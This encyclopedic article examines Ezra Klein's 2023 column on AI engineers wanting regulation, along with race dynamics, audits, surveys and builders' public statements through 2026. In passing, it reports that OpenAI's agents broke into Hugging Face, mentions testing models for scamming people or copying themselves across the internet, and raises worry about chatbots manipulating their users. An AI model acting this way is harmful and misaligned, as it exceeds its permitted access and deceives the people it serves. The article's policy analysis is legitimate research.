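# Ezra Klein's April 2023 column on AI engineers who want to be regulated

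## The column and Klein's other work on AI in 2023

"The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them" is an opinion column by the American journalist Ezra Klein, published in The New York Times on 16 April 2023. Klein reports that people who build advanced AI systems told him they want governments to regulate their industry. *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2023), a discussion thread opened the same day on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the column as saying they are "desperate to be regulated, even if it slows them down". Klein adds that they want regulation especially if it slows them down. They say that a company that slows to a safe pace on its own expects to lose to the companies that don't.

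Klein then names five priorities for lawmakers. The first is interpretability, or research into what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. The second is security, because a foreign government or a group of hackers could catch up by stealing a company's work. The third is a proper system of evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including harmful things) and audits (checks of a developer's claims by someone outside the company). The fourth is liability, so that developers bear at least some legal responsibility for harm their models cause. The fifth concerns chatbots that companies design to seem human. Klein said more about this worry in July 2023 to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. He feared systems that build a long personal relationship with a user and then use what they have learned to manipulate them.

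Klein started as a blogger in the mid-2000s, wrote for The American Prospect and The Washington Post, and co-founded the news site Vox in 2014. He moved to the New York Times in 2020, where he writes columns and hosts The Ezra Klein Show. At Vox he helped start Future Perfect, a section on the causes that interest effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists had worried about AI for years. Klein told 80,000 Hours that he was probably in touch with more people worried about AI risk than just about any other national political columnist, and that he had been "very friendly to this community".

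### March and April 2023

The column came out a month after OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4. GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, which means that OpenAI did not build it for one particular task and people can use it for many. The show notes to The Ezra Klein Show's *Freaked Out?* list exam results that illustrate this range and the improvement over the previous model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam, up from about the 10th for GPT-3.5. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the score rose from the 40th percentile to the 88th. GPT-4 also did better than 77 per cent of test-takers on a theory test for advanced sommeliers, up from about 46 per cent.

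On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. No leading laboratory agreed to the pause, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in mid-April that the company was not then training GPT-5. In a Monmouth University poll of 805 American adults early that year, 55 per cent were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

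Some of the doubt came from inside the companies. Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on getting AI systems to do what their makers and users intend. On 17 March he wrote on Twitter about the scramble to build language models into the whole economy, asking, "can we pause and think whether it is wise to do so?" In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, Leike reasoned that the technology was immature, that its makers did not understand how it worked, and that many systems relying on it might fail together.

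On 13 April Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, announced that he was working on a framework for AI legislation. He wanted independent experts to test AI systems before companies released them, and users to see the results. The framework was still an outline, and there was no bill yet.

### Three frameworks on the table

Governments elsewhere had gone further in drafting rules. The oldest of the three main texts was the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. It sorted uses of AI by risk and would have banned a few outright, including social scoring by public authorities and systems that harm people through subliminal manipulation. A longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and policing, would have stayed legal, but developers would have had to manage risks, keep technical records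 and make human oversight possible. Companies that ran chatbots would have had to tell people they were talking to a machine.

In April 2023, the EU's draft rules depended on what an AI system was for, but GPT-4 had no specific purpose. Critics warned that the developer of a general-purpose model could avoid the strictest duties, or pass them to its customers with a standard disclaimer. The EU later added rules for such models.

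The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, focused on the people affected by automated systems. It covered systems that could affect Americans' rights, opportunities or access to important services. The New York Times' *What Biden's Top A.I. Thinker Concluded We Should Do* highlights three of its demands: people should be able to opt out of an automated system and deal with a human, they should get a clear explanation of any decision the system makes about them, and the public should have a say in how companies develop and deploy AI. Courts could not enforce most of it. In his column, Klein asked when opting out is a real choice and when it amounts to withdrawing from society, as it would for someone told they are free not to use banks or the internet.

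The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on 11 April 2023, five days before the column appeared. They applied to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in China. The services' output had to be true and accurate, reflect "core socialist values" and not undermine state power. Providers would be responsible for their models' output as if they had written it themselves, and would have to pass a security assessment before launch and vouch for the legality of their training data. Read literally, these terms were severe, since no developer knew how to guarantee that a language model would produce only true statements. They were also hard to reconcile with a common American argument against slowing AI development, that China would never slow down.

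The European text therefore focused on uses of AI, the American one on individual rights, and the Chinese one on content. The AI engineers Klein described were complaining instead about the speed at which competition forced them to work, and a company could satisfy much of the European or American text without slowing down.

### From alarm to the workings of Washington

Klein's column on regulation came the month after his first big piece on AI for the Times, "This Changes Everything", which appeared on 12 March 2023, two days before GPT-4. In that first piece, which was alarmed in tone, he cited a survey in which AI researchers estimated the odds of human extinction, and he insisted that nobody understands these systems and that perhaps nobody can. A week later he recorded *My View on A.I.* (2023), a commentary for his podcast, in which he said that the world might be in a brief interval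 before change speeds up to a rate "far faster than is safe for society". Neither piece proposed a programme for lawmakers.

On 21 March, the Times published Klein's interview with Kelsey Piper, *A.I. Is About to Get Much Weirder. Here's What to Watch For* (2023). Piper wrote about AI for Vox and had argued since well before ChatGPT that people should take its dangers seriously. According to the show notes, they discussed whether to focus on slowing AI progress, which kinds of oversight could help do that, and whether the first disasters would be small enough to learn from. Piper had become more hopeful that year that regulators could keep up.

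In early April Klein appeared on Hard Fork, the Times's technology podcast, and answered listeners' questions on his own show. Some of his answers had little to do with safety. *Ezra Klein reflects on AI* (2023), a blog post of 8 April, quotes his response to the complaint that people who compare minds to language models dehumanise themselves. He replied that modern economies already dehumanise people by having them spend their lives on rule-bound work such as drafting contracts or marketing copy. He thought that over 25 to 150 years AI might push societies to value other things. But if automation just makes those workers useless to everyone else, he argued, it becomes a punishment that people choose to inflict on them "so the owners of A.I. capital can make more money". Because that outcome would be a choice, it is a political question.

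On 11 April Klein released an interview with Alondra Nelson, the sociologist who had led the work on the Blueprint. She had been a senior official in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy*). By now Klein was asking what a government should want from AI. His column on the engineers, which listed priorities for legislators, followed five days later, about five weeks after "This Changes Everything".

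His column of 28 May, on what he calls the "Matrix" theory of the mind, does not fit this progression neatly. The name comes from the film in which people download knowledge straight into their heads. Klein argues that the theory is wrong because much of the value of spending nine hours with a biography lies in the connections a reader makes along the way, which a summary skips. Slashdot's *The Problem with the Matrix Theory of AI-Assisted Human Learning* also quotes his example of residents who use GPT-4 to produce a 1,000-page objection to a housing development, which some official must then answer. Jonathan Frankle, chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, gave him a name for the wider pattern, the "boring apocalypse". In this pattern, one person has ChatGPT expand a few points into a long email, and the recipient has ChatGPT shorten it again. The harm comes from a product working as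 intended, and it is hard to see how an audit would help.

By the 80,000 Hours interview, released on 24 July, Klein was talking more about how rules get made than about what they should be. He expected Congress to act only after something went wrong, probably something fairly banal, such as a death, a failure of critical infrastructure, or a scam that empties many bank accounts. Political scientists call this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", in which nothing happens for years and then a lot happens at once. Legislators then use ideas that are already available, from people they already know and trust. That is why think tanks write reports that nobody seems to read. Klein said that if only seven people read one, five of them may be the congressional staff who have to work on the issue.

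Klein thought the people most frightened of AI were bad at dealing with Washington. When he asked his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, whose proposals in Congress he found most interesting, Wiblin admitted that he was not following American policy closely enough to say. Klein said he kept meeting friends who believed that AI might kill everyone but had not heard of Alondra Nelson or read Schumer's speeches. He said they preferred San Francisco, where the exciting work was. In their absence, politicians relied on the heads of AI companies, such as Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to explain the technology and what to do about it. Klein thought a small group could help change this. He recalled a cryptocurrency nonprofit in Washington, with perhaps six or twelve staff, that suddenly mattered when Congress began to fight over crypto, because it had spent years getting to know people there.

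Klein is also gloomier about politicians in the July interview than in the April column. In April he had written that regulators should not fear "imperfect rules that slow a young industry", but three months later he thought policymakers worried much more about slowing innovation, or about passing the wrong rule, than about AI moving too fast. Schumer had by then given the speech that launched SAFE Innovation, his plan for working out what an AI law should contain, and Klein noted that even the name put innovation at the centre. He did not take the heavy news coverage of AI as a sign that a law was near. Climate change and immigration had had plenty of attention for years, and he thought that heated public argument often made it harder to pass anything. He wanted the government to use the time to hire, so that it would have "300 excellent AI experts" when it needed them.

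### Klein's views in 2025 and 2026

Klein still holds most of these views, but one has clearly changed. In July 2023 he was not yet convinced that the next generation of language models would be a big step. By December 2025 he was. In StationLM's transcript of *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, he stands by "This Changes Everything" and says that the idea of AI as a modest technology is no longer tenable. He still takes the risk of extinction seriously, but he thinks that concentrating on it is a poor way to reduce it, partly because people who use a chatbot to tidy their desks find it hard to believe that AI will kill them. He is more afraid of a slow handover, over decades, in which each decision to let an AI system take charge is sensible but the decisions together leave people unable to run or understand their own society.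 He also still blames competition, and describes alignment as primarily a problem of markets, geopolitics and corporations. He has continued to interview people who write the rules. His guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026) was the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. In May 2026 he discussed how to direct AI towards the public good in All In with Chris Hayes' *AI and the Public Good with Ezra Klein* (2026). He had raised that subject with 80,000 Hours three years earlier, when he suggested that governments offer billion-dollar prizes for AI systems that solve scientific problems.

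## Klein's case for regulation and his five priorities

Klein's case for regulation rests on the engineers' complaint that competition makes them go too fast and cut too many corners. An executive may believe that her company's next model needs six more months of testing, but expect that Microsoft, Google or Meta would win her customers in the meantime with a model that was no better tested. Waiting would then badly hurt her company without making the public safer. If a law required every company to take the six months, none would be at a disadvantage for doing so.

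Klein told 80,000 Hours that the fear of falling behind works like a trump card, because any worry can be met with the reply that a rival will get ahead. AI companies still reason this way. According to Fudan University's summary of a 2026 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the company argued that a laboratory that paused AI development alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

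### The argument as a game

A small example game, which is not Klein's, makes the logic easier to check. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for being fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both go fast and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a commenter on the Slashdot thread used the name on the evening it opened. He said he worked on AI for a living and expected disaster from it, but that people at Google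 would carry on even if he stopped.

Suppose a government imposes a penalty, *p*, on any company that goes fast. Going fast then yields 4 − *p* against a careful rival and 1 − *p* against a fast one. Care yields 3 and 0, so any penalty above 1 makes care the best choice in both cases. The companies get 3 each, and neither is penalized. A company can therefore race today and still want a law against racing, though whether AI builders really want one is a separate dispute. The law has to cover everyone. If only A faces the penalty, A is careful, B goes fast, and A gets 0, which is worse for A than having no law.

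Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described the same problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but the three argued that these companies don't compete by skimping on safety because regulation, liability and customers' choices make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in a younger industry. The three also pointed out that the argument holds only if coming first is worth a lot, and that in many markets it isn't, because later entrants learn from the leader's mistakes.

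The result also depends on the companies preferring that both be safe rather than both unsafe. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each in a round, while two safe players get 1 each. Being unsafe is still the best choice in any single round, but now neither player has a reason to want a rule against it. Game theorists call this a Deadlock. The dilemma returns only because risk builds up over the race. A player gets 59 in total if both are always safe, and 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster if both are always unsafe, so the players start to want a rule once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent. Klein's claim that the industry wants regulation therefore depends on how much danger companies see to themselves, but the case for imposing regulation doesn't, because AI can also harm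 people who neither built it nor bought it.

Each side in the two-company game also chooses only once, without seeing the other's choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), instead lets two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is a firm's top speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the effective risk of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, all-out racing is no longer stable, and firms can hold back without government intervention. Between these thresholds, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

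In one of their examples, *g* is ½, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective risk is 0.9. If a firm with a small lead slows down for a while and its rival never does, the firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That small difference is enough to keep it racing. This result weakens the claim that only government can stop a race, but it doesn't remove the need for government, because the firms in the model care only about their own lost profits. A risk too small to slow them down could still be far too large for everyone else.

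### "Forcing it to be better"

Klein did not think politicians could win by promising to slow AI down. He told 80,000 Hours that the way to slow it was through "forcing it to be better". Lawmakers would set a standard that a company must meet before it releases a product, and the work of meeting it would cause the delay. He compared this to nuclear power, where American companies may not cut corners to build plants as fast as they can. Unlike a pause alone, a standard also gives companies something to do with the extra time.

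Klein's first priority, interpretability, would be the hardest to meet. Engineers train a model on data instead of writing its rules, so they can see it give a bad answer without knowing why. If they could trace what happens inside the model, they could look for faults before users ran into them. Klein called interpretability a question because researchers might never achieve it, but he warned that without it people would hand over more and more of society to algorithms they did not understand.

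By July, Klein saw a political use for the difficulty of explaining a model's output. He thought it possible to win a fight for a standard that "basically renders the major systems null and void right now". Experts had told Schumer that such explanations might be impossible, but Schumer had kept the requirement in his framework, and Klein wanted it too. A requirement that nobody can meet amounts to a ban, but Klein suggested that Congress might apply it particularly to AI used for certain purposes, which would leave other uses open. Wiblin thought the requirement would also give companies a reason to pay for research into how their models work.

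Klein's second priority was preventing theft through strong cybersecurity at every firm that builds AI systems above a certain size. He found it ridiculous that the United States blocked exports of advanced chips to China while hoping that every 26-year-old engineer at OpenAI followed the security rules. Security would slow companies less than an interpretability standard would. It matters mainly because it protects the other rules, since a foreign government that steals a model can run it beyond the reach of American audits and courts. A company that is less likely to lose its lead to theft can also more easily give up some of that lead to do more testing.

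In the July interview, Klein discussed security mainly in connection with licences for training the largest models. He said that if AI is a powerful weapon, of course the government should want trusted workers in a tightly regulated facility, but if it is a consumer product, a licence that only Google, Meta and Microsoft have the lawyers to obtain looks like a government-protected monopoly. He had gone back and forth on licensing and expected Congress to find it hard to accept.

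Klein argued that evaluations and audits should cover everything from bias to a model's ability to scam people or copy itself across the internet. In April 2023 companies decided for themselves whether and how to test, and Klein called the results "voluntary, opaque and inconsistent". Wiblin described a stricter system, in which an outside auditor tries to make a model do dangerous things before its release and sends it back for more work if it does them. If the auditors could find the faults, this system would make AI safer and slow its development.

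Klein had talked to some auditors and was "very far from convinced" that anyone understood AI models well enough to audit them. A model that kept learning after its release would be even harder to audit, because the version people were using a month later would not be the one the auditor had approved. He also worried about what he called "audit-washing", in which a company points to an audit it has passed and everyone relaxes, though nobody can say what passing proves. He thought audits made good sense if models improved slowly, but he was not sure that any policy would work well if they improved very fast.

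Fudenberg and Koh still give a reason to want outside checks. Companies keep their newest models to themselves for a time, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk in their model, companies keep holding back only if this period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal progress. Even if the evaluator couldn't prove that a model is safe, it might show each company that the others are not cheating.

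Klein's fourth priority, liability, would apply after harm occurred, but companies would have to plan for it in advance. American law puts most of the responsibility for social media posts on the people who write them. Klein thought this approach suited AI badly, because a business that buys access to OpenAI's model may have little power over how it behaves. He compared AI to a microwave. The manufacturer owes nothing if he hits someone with it, but is responsible if it explodes because it was badly built. The manufacturer also has to plan for a four-year-old who pounds on all the buttons at once.

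Klein would have made developers liable for harm they could reasonably have predicted, prevented or tested for, and left arguments over what was reasonable to the courts. A company would then want records of its "red teaming", or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, that would impress a judge. He imagined a lawsuit turning up emails in which OpenAI staff said a model wasn't ready and managers chose to release it anyway to beat Google. He did not think the models of 2023 could give real help building a biological weapon, but said that if they could, releasing them while users knew how to get around their safeguards would be negligent.

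In the game, liability is a penalty equal to the likely damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them. Lawmakers don't have to define "careful" in advance. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so, as Askell and colleagues note, it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

The last priority, humanness, concerns how companies make money from AI that seems human. Klein told 80,000 Hours that, if he were king, he would say "you can't make any money using AI to do consumer manipulation". His examples were Replika, a chatbot designed to have a personal relationship with its user, and Pi, a chatbot from Inflection AI. He admired Pi and found it really nice to talk to, which was part of what worried him.

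He also connected this to speed. If a quick route to huge profits exists, companies will take it and cut corners, and he thought people worried about AI risk had neglected this. He mentioned advertising, as well as trading funds that might build a system they don't understand and release it into the markets. In the game, a ban on the most profitable uses would lower the payoff of 4 that a company gets by going fast against a careful rival. Suppose it falls to 2 and nothing else changes. A company would then do best to match its rival, whether the rival is careful or fast. It would no longer be tempted to rush ahead of a careful rival, but it might still rush for fear that the other company will. Klein admitted that he had no worked-out policy here.

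### The race with China

All five priorities would be national laws, which can't bind other countries' governments. Klein saw two races, one between companies and one between the United States, or the West, and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is much harder across borders. Critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already warn of losing ground to competitors. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can move abroad fairly easily. Klein's standards for release would limit this way of avoiding regulation if they applied to everything sold in the United States, wherever its maker was based, but they wouldn't affect a system that the Chinese government built for its own use.

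The objection assumes that China would keep racing regardless of what the United States did. China's draft rules of April 2023 count against a strong version of that claim. They would have made providers responsible for the truth of their models' output, which shows that Beijing was willing to burden its AI companies during a supposed race. But the rules covered services for the public, and Beijing's aim was to control what Chinese citizens could read. They are therefore weak evidence that China would slow its most advanced research in response to an American slowdown.

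Others dispute the premise of a race with China. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Graylin says one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries is the belief that China won't slow down if America does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that this model gets the payoffs wrong. A country that races makes its rival more likely to race and puts itself in more danger, so racing may not be in its own interest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would change America's position too little to matter.

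The technology industry also has a stake in the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used it to argue for lighter regulation, along with export controls and military partnerships, but acknowledges that some people who tell the story believe it. Even someone who fears China most has good reason to support Klein's proposal on security against theft, while opposing the rest.

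An international agreement would answer the objection more fully, but Klein doubted one was possible. People often proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He replied that uranium is hard to get and hard to enrich, that inspections had not stopped North Korea or Pakistan, and that everyone had seen what a nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima. He asked whether the United States would bomb Brazil if Brazil wanted a powerful AI of its own. A deal would also have to meet the conditions Anthropic gave in 2026, in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped.

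The two governments have at least begun to talk. A meeting in Geneva in May 2024 went badly, according to the think tank Brookings, partly because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to try again. By 21 September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) had described a proposal for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. After a summit in Washington that week, both governments said they would set up a channel for such incidents, though CBS News saw no major breakthrough in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

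At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That week the US government had also tightened China's access to advanced chips.

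These talks show that the two countries can agree on some things while competing, but nothing they announced limits how fast either develops AI. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, restraint depends on each side seeing early what the other is building. A channel for reporting incidents gives each side a little of this visibility, but only after something has gone wrong.

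## Do AI builders want to be slowed down?

Klein bases his account of what AI builders want on private conversations with people he does not name. The conversations are good evidence that some well-placed people in the industry wanted regulation in 2023. They can't show how many people Klein asked, how many disagreed, or whether those who wanted regulation would have supported any particular law.

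Anonymity lets people contradict their employers. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 people who research or build AI, and collected only broad personal details to encourage honest answers. But anonymity also prevents anyone from comparing what an unnamed engineer told Klein with what she did afterwards.

Klein was also close to the people most worried about AI, who had good reason to talk to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much who he heard from could matter. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. People at a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent before it began. The surveys were more than two years apart and worded slightly differently, but part of the gap probably comes from who chose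 to attend.

Engineers, executives and companies may also want different things. An engineer can want a slower pace without the power to set it. An executive has more power but answers to investors. Klein told 80,000 Hours that Sam Altman probably wouldn't keep his job for long if he declared that AI had gone too far. A company's aims are easiest to judge from its releases and lobbying. The title of Klein's column mentions only engineers, but he said in July 2023 that many of the top people at AI companies had told him they wished some international public body would eventually take over the work.

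### Sincerity, self-interest and hype

The simplest explanation is that the builders mean what they say, but competition stops them from acting on it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, described his colleagues this way when he resigned in September 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said that researchers could see the dangers clearly and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not call the companies' safety work fake.

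Klein was not fully convinced by this explanation in 2023. He found it "a little bit weird" that so many people terrified of AI worked at the companies building it, while so few had moved to Washington to argue for laws. He didn't think money was their main reason, but thought they enjoyed the work and each other's company. Wiblin replied that until recently most of them had expected nothing useful from government. The fear could be real under either account, but if Klein is right, some builders would stay even if competition eased.

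A more cynical explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to serve itself at the public's expense. On this view, a market leader asks for regulation to protect its lead. If the lawyers, tests and paperwork for a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in sales would spend a thousandth of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million in sales would spend all of its revenue. The large company also knows more about the technology than the regulator, so it can steer the rules towards what it already does.

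Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), found that experts worried more about the opposite outcome, and most feared that industry would win weak rules or none. They held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies shaped which issues policymakers discussed. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

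This matters for Klein's claim because a company can call for regulation in general and then weaken each proposal that would burden it. It can also ask for a rule it already follows. But a rule isn't bad just because a company gains from it. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public. They also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, since companies have made them when it suited their interests.

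A third explanation is that talk of danger is advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, cites the journalist Brian Merchant, who made this argument in the Los Angeles Times two weeks before Klein's column. Merchant thinks that executives exaggerate what AI can do, both good and bad, to attract investors and customers. Klein knew of a similar complaint from people working on bias and misinformation. They thought that those warning of extinction were, knowingly or not, helping to funnel money to a handful of companies.

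Advertising explains an executive's speeches better than an engineer's private complaints, which no customer hears. It is also a poor explanation for some of what staff say in public. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic was preparing to offer its shares to the public at the time, so this would have been an odd way to promote the company.

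Barrett's second complaint is harder to answer. He says that by asking for national and even global rules, executives draw attention away from what they could do themselves, such as testing their own models more strictly without waiting for Congress or the United Nations. If Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI is moving too fast, Barrett says, he should slow down his own company. An executive who sincerely fears AI can still find it convenient to leave slowing down to someone else.

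### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more people than Klein could, but most are about how dangerous AI is, not whether to regulate it. The figure Klein quoted in "This Changes Everything" came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that asks AI researchers for forecasts. It wrote to about 4,270 researchers, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. Only 162 people answered the question about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10 per cent.

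A different group of respondents considered extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general. Their median was 5 per cent, although losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause such a disaster. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording or the choice of respondents must have affected the answers. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that framing affects answers, so it asks similar questions in several ways.

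The group repeated the survey with nearly identical questions in October 2023, six months after Klein's column (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). This time 2,778 researchers answered, about 15 per cent of those invited. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, which 1,321 people answered, the median was again 5 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very large estimates. The researchers broadly agreed that work on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. That disagreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers as a whole wanted to slow down.

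The largest of these surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found less alarm. In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis covers only the 4,260 who completed it, about 4 per cent of those invited. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3 per cent of those who answered named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. Under 2 per cent named the speed of development.

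O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets, but respondents named only their greatest worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent might still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which already happen. The survey's sample also differs from Klein's contacts, since 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Those at companies were more likely than the others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

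The same survey supports Klein on responsibility. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Among respondents working in industry, 43 per cent also opposed a common industry practice, saying that companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. A company's conduct is therefore a poor guide to what its researchers think.

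There is less direct evidence on regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, in which experts and the public both wanted more regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports less support among AI researchers on a much narrower question, whether governments should now regulate AI systems that might have experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2 (strong agreement), AI researchers averaged −0.09 and the public averaged 0.81. The researchers were more willing to ask developers to put safeguards in place now (0.79), and they rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems (−1.17).

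Familiarity with the arguments may also affect the answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. Learning about the subject might make people worry, or worried people might be more likely to learn about it. Either way, Klein's contacts could be unusually well informed and unusually frightened. None of these surveys took a representative sample of staff at the leading companies, which a proper test of his claim would need.

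### Builders who have spoken publicly

By 2026, many builders had publicly endorsed something like what Klein heard in private. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. Jan Leike, who in 2023 had questioned the rush to deploy language models and has since moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, signed it.

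The statement signed by 1,134 AI staff is better evidence than anonymous conversations, but its request is modest. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the signatories wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown later and did not ask anyone to slow down at once. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, which was easy for them because it imposed no duties on them. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

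Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years at the two companies, did more than sign a statement. He said he was leaving the industry altogether and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." His resignation makes it hard to dismiss his fear as marketing. Hubinger agreed that the danger was real, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but he stayed. Their choices fit Klein's observation that people who work on AI are often frightened of it. But two people can't show what most of their colleagues think, and someone who resigns over a company's conduct is likely to be more worried than those who stay.

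Four days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to employees', that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed his call the same day.

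Amodei committed Anthropic to only the first of these steps without waiting for others. An evaluator can check whether a company is keeping its promises, but can't slow it down unless it has promised to go slower. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He said that "pacing" did not mean halting the training of models.

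Amodei also wrote in his essay that calls to pause or slow AI in 2023 "made little sense", because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers that worried him. He did call for regulation that year, including in Senate testimony in July. So at least one leading executive wanted rules without seeing much value in delay for its own sake. Klein's engineers wanted regulation especially if it slowed them down, but their bosses may not have shared that view.

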